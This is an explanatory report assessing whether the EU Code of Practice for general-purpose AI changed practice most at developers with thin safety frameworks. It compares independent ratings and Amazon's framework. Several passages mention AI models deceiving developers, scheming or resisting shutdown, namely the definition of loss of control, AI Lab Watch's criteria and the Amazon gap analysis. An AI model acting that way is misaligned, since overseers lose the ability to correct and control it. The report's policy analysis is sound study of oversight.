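# Did the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI matter most for signatories with thin safety frameworks?

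## What the Code requires, and which signatories it binds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products) can use it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. One of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. It commits them to write, apply and update a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks from its models and decides whether to proceed with a model.

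Among the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had established safety policies, while those at Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and Aleph Alpha were thin, recent or absent. The claim under test is that the Code changed most in this second group and little at the three leading labs. This is plausible because a common standard should require the most change from companies furthest below it. But a company with a thin safety policy may also have models too small for the safety chapter to cover, in which case the chapter would not change what it does.

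Testing the claim means asking whether the safety chapter bound each company, how far the company's earlier practice fell short of the chapter's requirements, what observably changed after July 2025, and whether the Code caused the change. The evidence is mostly public documents, which may not reflect what a company does, because it may have policies it has not published or fail to follow those it has published.

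### Two layers of duty in the AI Act

*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act with the July 2026 amendments, sets out the current rules for general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to every provider, meaning any company that places such a model on the EU market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models), inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models "with systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of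 the documentation duties in Article 53, but only if the model carries no systemic risk.

A model counts as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic additions and multiplications). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. It says in its published answers to common questions that it does not expect providers of undesignated models below the threshold to notify it or to comply with the safety and security obligations.

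A developer can work out roughly where it stands. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the number of training examples. The usual estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

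A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9.0 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, just above it.

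The smaller model is only 10^24 operations below the threshold, and a heavy round of further training could use up that margin. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as development of the same model, so later training adds to the total. Compute spent on generating synthetic training data also counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. The total is even harder for outsiders to estimate, because companies often publish neither the parameter count nor the number of tokens.

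A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. That can happen before training starts, because companies plan and allocate compute in advance. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones despite the compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof, it cannot rely on safeguards (a model with good safeguards still presents the risk), and the Article 55 duties continue unless and until the Commission accepts the argument. So a company above 10^25 is very likely bound, though an outsider who knows only the compute figure cannot be certain.

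The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendments did not change the enforcement date. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All versions that descend from one pre-training run count as one model, so a product launched in 2026 under a new name can still qualify for the later deadline.

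The Code adds detail to duties already in the Act, and its chapters follow the Act's division of those duties. According to the European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters cover all providers' duties under Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter covers the duties that Article 55 places on a small number of providers. A provider that declines to sign has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance by other means, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's. This makes it harder to tell what effect the Code had, because Article 55 would have required some of what signatories did after July 2025 anyway.

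### The Safety and Security Framework

The safety chapter contains ten commitments. Alexander Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting, reproduces their full text in *Code of Practice* (2025). Commitment 1 is the Framework itself. Commitments 2 to 4 cover the assessment that the Framework governs: identifying the risks, analysing them, and determining whether they are acceptable. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations and Commitment 6 covers security. The other four cover reports on individual models (7), responsibility inside the company (8), serious incidents (9), and documentation and publication (10).

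The Framework has to describe the company's processes for all of this at a high level. In addition it must contain:

- the points in a model's life, such as a level of training compute or a stage of development, at which the company runs lighter evaluations between full assessments;
- the criteria for accepting a risk, including risk tiers, with a justification for them;
- the safety and security measures that the company would need at each tier;
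- an estimate of when the company expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached so far;
- whether, and by what process, outsiders such as governments influence a decision to proceed;
- who is responsible for which part of risk management, and how the company updates the document.

The most important requirements concern the tiers. The company must define them in terms of what a model can do, they must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. For example, a tier for cyber offence might begin where a model can break into a well-defended test network without human help. The company must also explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for evaluations that understate a model's abilities and for safeguards that users get around. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company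 must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

A company must always set tiers for four risks. The first is a model helping to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, but may use acceptance criteria other than tiers for them.

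A company must confirm its Framework, meaning obtain the internal approvals for it, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. A developer that realises on 1 March that a planned training run will cross the threshold must notify the Commission by 15 March and confirm its Framework by 12 April, possibly months before anyone can use the model. The company must give the AI Office access to the full, unredacted text within five business days of confirmation.

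The Commission expected companies that were already training a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, for release after that date, to notify it within two weeks. Their first Frameworks were due four weeks after that, around the middle of September 2025. But the Commission promised to treat signatories that did not meet every commitment at once as acting in good faith, so a Framework from late 2025 would not in itself suggest that a company had ignored the Code.

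A signatory must reassess its Framework at least every 12 months from the model's release, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework or the company's adherence to it has become inadequate. The assessment must record any instance in which the company departed from its Framework, and why. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains the changes. An outsider comparing two published versions could learn a good deal from the changelog, if the company publishes it.

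The Framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the chapter's glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available. The leading labs' established practices therefore help set the minimum for other signatories, which favours the claim that the Code mattered most for those with thin frameworks. But the definition requires more than those practices, so on paper the leading labs had to improve too.

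Commitment 8 affects how a company is organised. The simplest way to satisfy it is to assign oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and support and monitoring of risk management to an executive who does not also run research or product development. A developer with a short policy and no separate risk function has more work to do on this commitment than on the Framework document, and almost none of that work would be visible from outside.

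### Model Reports, outside testing and incidents

A Model Report applies the company's Framework, which describes how it handles risk in general, to one model. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the safeguards and their known limits, and a high-level account of the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company must send an updated report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a stronger model is less than a month away. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the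 full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version with the core justification.

In addition to the signatory's own tests, qualified evaluators with no financial or managerial dependence on the company must test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. First, a company may go without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the added uncertainty. Second, it may go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code appeared, provided the company knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk, and must create no materially different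 danger. This second exception also appears in the rules on publication.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the model's parameters, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

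Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may put less detail into Model Reports, assign risk oversight to a single board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. They must still have a Framework, and they face the same Framework deadlines as larger signatories such as Google.

Another exemption depends on capability and could matter more. The security commitment, Commitment 6, does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing something weaker than a free alternative. A developer some way behind the frontier may therefore be exempt, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have to meet the commitment in full. If so, the Code's security requirements are lightest for the companies where the claim predicts the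 largest change.

### What companies must publish

Most of what the safety chapter requires goes to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) likewise states that companies should publish high-level summaries when that is needed to reduce risks. The measure does not specify who judges whether publication is necessary, so in practice the company makes the first decision.

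| Material | To the AI Office | To the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | Complete text, within five business days of confirmation | Summary, where needed to assess or mitigate risk; none if all the company's models are "similarly safe or safer" |
| Model Report | Complete text by release, with redactions only where national security law requires them | Summary under the same condition; none if the model is "similarly safe or safer" |
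| Serious incident reports | Within two to 15 days | No duty to publish |
| Detailed records of architecture, evaluations and mitigations | On request | No duty to publish |
| Criteria for choosing outside evaluators after release | No separate delivery | Published, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" |

Outsiders therefore cannot tell why a signatory has no public Framework. It may provide no systemic-risk model, in which case it does not need a Framework. It may have given the AI Office a complete Framework and decided that a public summary was unnecessary. Its models may all qualify as similarly safe, or they may all predate August 2025 and have until 2027 to comply. It may also be in breach.

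The evaluator criteria are a somewhat better test, because their publication does not depend on a judgement of need. If a company clearly provides a new and more capable systemic-risk model, its failure to publish criteria for outside evaluators to apply for access is harder to excuse than a failure to publish its Framework.

The conditional wording also makes it harder to attribute a safety framework to the Code when a company does publish one, because the voluntary Seoul commitments of 2024 and California's SB 53 both call for a public framework without the Code's condition.

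### Signing is not the same as being bound

Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the Code, even if its models fall far below the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission's guidelines let such providers adopt the safety commitments voluntarily. But the chapter's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so the commitments to assess the model, report on it and write a Framework before its release have nothing to apply to if a signatory has no such model.

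The European Commission's page lists 21 signatories. They include the three leading labs as well as Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and Aleph Alpha. The other 13 are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. In addition, xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. An earlier version of the page had 28 names plus xAI. Eight small organisations no longer appear, and AI Studio Delta has joined. All eight companies that matter for the claim appear on both versions. Meta appears on neither, but Article 55 still applies to it if it places a systemic-risk model on the EU market.

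The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement that Zacherl reproduces. Even if there were 15, the chapter would not apply to at least seven of the 22 companies that signed it, and to more if some of the 15 never signed. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says only that "most of the relevant providers" have signed and are implementing the Code, and does not name them. The chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as example models, all from the leading labs.

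The chairs' figure was a drafting assumption from July 2025, and more models have passed the threshold since. The chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier to contest. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". One company can have several models above the threshold, so there may be fewer providers than models. Still, a signatory that the chapter did not cover in 2025 may come under it later just by using more compute in its next training run.

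An official list of systemic-risk models would settle much of this. Article 52(6) of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's edition, requires the Commission to publish one and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Neither the Commission's page about the Code nor its August 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, includes such a list. The missing list hardly matters for the three leading labs, since the chairs named their models as typical cases. For Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and Aleph Alpha, the answer has to come from compute estimates and the companies' own disclosures.

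## How independent reviewers rate the developers' safety frameworks

How much the Code could change at a company depends on what the company already had in July 2025. A safety framework counts as mature here if the company published it before that month and it names the severe risks it covers, sets thresholds at which a model needs extra protection, ties safeguards to those thresholds, and makes particular people or bodies responsible. There must also be public evidence that the company applied the framework to a model it released. This last condition is the hardest to meet, since a company can quickly write a policy by following its competitors' published ones. Most reviewers think all the frameworks, including the mature ones, are fairly weak.

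### Which companies had published one

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023 and keeps an index of those companies have published under the Seoul commitments. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a framework. Six had signed the whole Code (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere), and xAI had signed only its safety chapter. The other five were Meta, Magic, Naver, G42 and NVIDIA.

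Mistral was one of six companies that had promised a framework but not published one. IBM, according to METR, had summarised its existing AI governance practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". Aleph Alpha's absence from METR's index doesn't show whether it has a framework, because the index covers only companies that made the Seoul promise, and Aleph Alpha never did.

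Mistral was behind on its Seoul commitment well before the Code came out. In February 2025 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not met every part of it. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* lists Mistral among the ten, along with Meta and xAI, which have since published frameworks.

The developers' frameworks vary in completeness. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine elements across the twelve frameworks, including capability thresholds, security for model parameters, conditions for halting deployment, and an evaluation schedule. The frameworks of the three leading labs and Microsoft contain all nine. Amazon's contains eight, lacking only conditions for halting a model's development. xAI's contains six and Cohere's four. Cohere's has no capability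 thresholds and deals mainly with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

METR records only whether a framework includes an element, so a vague sentence can count as much as a detailed procedure. Still, based on the comparison, "thin" is a poor description of Amazon's and Microsoft's written frameworks. "Recent" is more accurate, because both companies published theirs in early 2025, while Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

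The Code requires tiers for four risks, including harmful manipulation. Of the seven signatories' frameworks in METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind's covers manipulation, and Google added it in a version published after the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft all named weapons, cyberattacks and some form of AI autonomy or automated AI research as risks, but left out manipulation. Companies with detailed frameworks would therefore have had to add it, as would those with thin ones.

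### How the texts compare

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve frameworks in much more detail. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four dimensions with equal weight:

- risk identification, which covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and models of how a risk turns into harm;
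- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk the company will accept and the thresholds that follow from this;
- risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and monitoring;
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who can object, who audits, and what the company discloses.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion that it does not mention, 25% if it addresses the criterion partially and with few details, 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if nothing is missing. Firm wording earns more than hedged wording, so "we will" scores above "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, after which two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The results for the companies that signed at least the safety chapter were:

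| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
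| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that copies the best existing practice on every criterion. It is three times the median. (The paper's abstract puts it at 51%, but the four ceilings in the full results average 54%.)

How large the differences between companies look depends on what they are compared with. Anthropic scores 16 percentage points higher than Amazon and Microsoft and 26 higher than Cohere, but 66 below full marks. On a scale up to 100%, the signatories are close together near the bottom. However, full marks would require the standards of industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational.

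The peer ceiling is a fairer comparison, because every part of it already appears in at least one company's framework. It is also closer, though not identical, to the Code's requirement for "state-of-the-art" risk management. Anthropic falls 20 points short of it, OpenAI 21, Google DeepMind 34, Amazon and Microsoft 36, and Cohere 46. Amazon and Microsoft therefore had nearly twice as far to go as Anthropic and OpenAI, as we would expect if the claim were true. Google DeepMind does not fit this pattern. It scored only two points above Amazon and Microsoft, a difference too small to mean much when the scoring depends on judgement.

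Google's score is low partly because its framework uses hedged wording and partly because, on governance, it gives little detail about who decides. The researchers scored Anthropic's framework of May 2025, and METR's index records no update to Amazon's or Microsoft's by December 2025, so these three companies' scores describe the frameworks that existed when the Code appeared. Google's score describes a later version, which scored lower on several criteria than the one it replaced. Google may therefore have been somewhat further ahead of Amazon and Microsoft in July 2025 than the table suggests.

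Despite their lower overall scores, the less prepared companies did better in some areas. Amazon scored 74% on security measures, the highest of all twelve companies, and Microsoft scored 49%, compared with 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft both run large cloud businesses, which may explain their higher scores. Microsoft also scored highest for naming who is responsible for managing a risk and for internal audit. Both Amazon and Microsoft were weakest at identifying risks.

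Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, but they did not align the two, so a score of 18% does not mean 18% compliance. A few criteria are close enough to compare:

- The Code favours giving risk management its own executive. For having an executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75%, Microsoft 25%, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon 0%.
- The Code also suggests oversight by a board committee or another independent body. OpenAI scored 90% for a board risk committee and Anthropic 25%, while Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft scored 10% or less.
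- The Code requires companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. No company scored above 10% for a process to find new kinds of risk.
- The Code requires measurable risk tiers. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, though a threshold can be measurable without being a number.

These comparisons only partly support the claim. Amazon and Microsoft had more to add overall, but OpenAI or Google had just as much to add on some of the Code's central requirements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes a similar weakness across the industry, where companies often don't state explicitly why they chose their thresholds or how an evaluation result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The Code requires companies to justify their thresholds.

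These ratings assess the companies' written frameworks, which some companies do not follow. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although its framework commits it to sharing evaluation results. They also checked only whether a process exists, so a framework could still earn marks for a threshold set far too high.

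### What the companies did

Two studies from before or around the time of the Code looked at conduct as well as documents, and they place Microsoft very differently.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rates what AI companies do to prevent catastrophes. It gives the most weight to testing models for dangerous capabilities and to preventing a model from scheming against its developer. On 13 July 2025, three days after the Code was published, Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17% and Microsoft 3%. On risk assessment alone, Anthropic scored 44%, OpenAI 32%, Google DeepMind 29% and Microsoft 1%.

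Google and Microsoft are two percentage points apart in SaferAI's scores for their framework texts, but 28 points apart in AI Lab Watch's scores for their risk assessment. The two scales differ, but that can't fully explain such a large contrast. It suggests that in July 2025 Microsoft had a reasonably complete framework but had shown very little use of it, so it did not meet the last condition for a mature framework. Microsoft had an excuse, though, because it mostly distributed OpenAI's models at the time and had few advanced models of its own to test. The scorecard does not include Amazon, Mistral, IBM or Aleph Alpha.

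Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft a much better rating in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the US government, covering areas such as adversarial testing, protection of model parameters, watermarking and public reporting. The researchers turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

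OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), Anthropic 24 (80.0%), Google 23 (76.7%), Microsoft 22 (73.3%), Amazon 20 (66.7%), IBM 16 (53.3%) and Cohere 13 (43.4% in the paper). The average was 53.3%, the same as IBM's score.

The order matches the claim's division between more and less prepared companies, but the study is a poor measure of safety frameworks. It credits companies for things the safety chapter doesn't cover, such as supporting education and protecting children. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they made no audio or image models that needed it. The study's evidence also ends on 31 December 2024, before Amazon and Microsoft published their frameworks.

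Some individual indicators are more useful. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models adversarially for every risk named in the White House commitments. On protecting model parameters, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 66.7%, while IBM and Cohere scored zero. IBM's zero means Wang and colleagues found no public documentation of its practices in this area, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security private.

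In the one older comparison that includes Amazon, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored company safety policies against a list of best practices and gave Amazon 58% and Anthropic 82%. Amazon did well on the physical security of its data centres and lost points on reporting and outside audits. SaferAI's later scores similarly put Amazon first on security measures but well behind Anthropic overall.

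### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey. Five of the companies answered the survey, but Mistral did not. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in six areas, though not every reviewer graded every area. They graded against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas.

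One of the six areas is safety frameworks. The grades for the same area in the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), provide a comparison from around the time of the Code:

| Company | Overall, 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Safety framework, July 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ |
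| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not graded | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the index's tables and a C+ in its written results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported it as a C.

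Mistral came last overall and got an F for its safety framework because it had not published one. Its only grade above an F was a D- for information sharing. Mistral replied that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to an AFP report published by eNCA, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, while most of the higher-ranked companies keep theirs closed. Its objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, but weaker for the missing framework, since a developer of downloadable models can still say which risks it tests for and what would stop a release.

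Reviewers also rated Mistral poorly before the Code. SaferAI graded six companies in October 2024, rating Mistral and Meta "very weak" and OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", with Anthropic first, according to *Time*'s report *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Meta then published a framework, which now has a C-. The two assessments used different methods, but there is no sign in either that Mistral's public position improved.

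The leading labs' grades are harder to reconcile with the claim. All three rose between July 2025 and July 2026, by two steps for Anthropic and Google and one for OpenAI. Most of the rise came by December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave all three a C+ for their frameworks. Anthropic then gained a step and Google lost one. If the frameworks really improved that much, these companies changed more in the Code's first year than they should have if the claim were right.

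But a rise of a step or two in grade is weak evidence of improvement. Z.ai rose from an F to a D- without publishing a framework, partly because reviewers gave it credit for having dedicated safety teams. The panel of reviewers also changed somewhat between editions, and reviewers could change the weights they applied. They credited the three leading labs with fuller documents but criticised all three for weakening earlier promises to pause if a model became too dangerous. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A single letter grade cannot show that a framework has become longer and more detailed while the company's most important commitment has weakened.

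The index has two further problems as a test of the Code. Signing the Code is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company can improve its evidence in that area just by signing. And the safety framework area uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, although the institute's reviewers did the grading. Both the index and Stelling and colleagues place Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google, but they agree partly because they used the same material.

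### Which study covers which company

The five main studies cover different companies at different times. The table shows any score or grade that a study gives. A dash means the study does not assess the company.

| Study | Evidence up to | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | Mistral | IBM | Aleph Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, White House promises | December 2024 | 80% | 83% | 77% | 67% | 73% | – | 53% | – |
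| AI Lab Watch, overall | July 2025 | 27% | 17% | 21% | – | 3% | – | – | – |
| METR, published framework | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Governance summary only | – |
| Stelling and colleagues, framework text | Before February 2026 | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 18% | – | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute, framework grade | June 2026 | B- | C+ | C | – | – | F | – | – |

No index rates all the relevant signatories before and after the Code. Only the Future of Life Institute's series uses roughly the same method before and after July 2025, and it omits Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Aleph Alpha and added Mistral only in 2026. It can therefore show change at the leading labs, where the Code should have had little effect if it mattered most for signatories with thin frameworks, but not at these five companies, where the effect should have been largest. For Amazon and Microsoft, the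 scores for their framework texts are a good baseline, but evidence of any later change has to come from the companies' own documents.

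## Amazon: a framework published five months before the Code

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, after endorsing the Seoul commitments. The framework covers only models that Amazon develops, mainly its Nova family. Amazon also sells other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude, through its cloud service Bedrock. Anthropic remains the provider of Claude under the AI Act, so its safety work on Claude is not evidence about Amazon's practice.

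The framework sets one "critical capability threshold" in each of three areas:

- **Weapons:** the model can instruct a non-expert well enough for that person to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyber offence:** the model can help a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge, to discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
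- **Automated AI research:** the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

In the first two areas, the model must provide "uplift", meaning help beyond what the person could get from public research or tools such as internet search.

Amazon promises to test its frontier models during training, before release and before major updates. It starts with a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the most a model can do. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and protect its parameters from theft. Amazon then runs a second evaluation to check whether the safeguards work, and will not deploy the model if they don't.

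If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports it to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership approves the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. Amazon promises to publish information about the evaluation with each launch and to revisit the framework at least once a year.

### Where the framework falls short of the safety chapter

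Amazon therefore had the basic process that the Code requires: thresholds, tests, safeguards and a decision. What it lacked was breadth and outside accountability.

Amazon's framework omits harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four mandatory risks, and mostly omits loss of control. Its threshold for automated AI research comes closest to covering loss of control, but Amazon's concern there is that faster research could produce models that are more dangerous for weapons and cyberattacks. A model that deceived its developer or resisted shutdown would not cross that threshold unless it could also do the researchers' jobs.

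In the framework, Amazon describes working with specialised firms and academics who try to make models misbehave, but it doesn't promise an independent test for each risk. It promises "rapid remediation" of incidents, without deadlines or a duty to tell a regulator. These omissions are understandable in a voluntary policy from February 2025, but Amazon would need to add the missing commitments under the Code.

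Amazon's thresholds are also harder to apply than they look, because they depend on judgements about what counts as "material" uplift or "reliably" producing a weapon, while the Code requires measurable tiers. Each area has only one threshold, whereas in the excerpts that METR collected, OpenAI's framework has two levels and Microsoft's has four. Amazon's framework therefore requires nothing extra of a dangerous model that falls just short of the threshold. This matters most for AI research, where a model that did nearly all of a research team's work would still not count as "fully automating" it.

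Amazon's framework also falls short on responsibility. It leaves the decision with senior leadership instead of providing the independent oversight that the Code favours, and one of the three recipients of a warning is the executive whose team built the model. The Code requires a forecast of when Amazon's models might reach a threshold, but the framework has none. It also contains no commitment to stop training a model that becomes too dangerous.

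### The Nova Premier evaluation

Amazon had applied the framework to a model before the Code was final. On 7 July 2025, three days before the Commission published the Code, Amazon researchers reported tests of Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*). They concluded that it was below all three thresholds and safe for public release.

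Nova Premier was more capable in biology than its predecessor, Nova Pro. Its score for finding the error in a laboratory procedure rose from 34% to 48%, and its score on a harder test with written answers rose from 10% to 23%. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then asked the model 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer without seeing one another's scores.

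The model refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

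That is less reassuring than the paper's main conclusion, that the model was safe to release. The study also didn't measure uplift directly, because it didn't compare people who had the model with people who had only the internet. Its questions didn't cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Krishna and colleagues call the study exploratory and promise more rigorous ones for later models.

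Amazon tested cyber offence with 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. Nova Premier showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro but solved no more of the challenges. Amazon's own security teams also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that would evade detection and to find unknown flaws in software. They judged the model to be below the threshold, and no outside evaluator checked this area.

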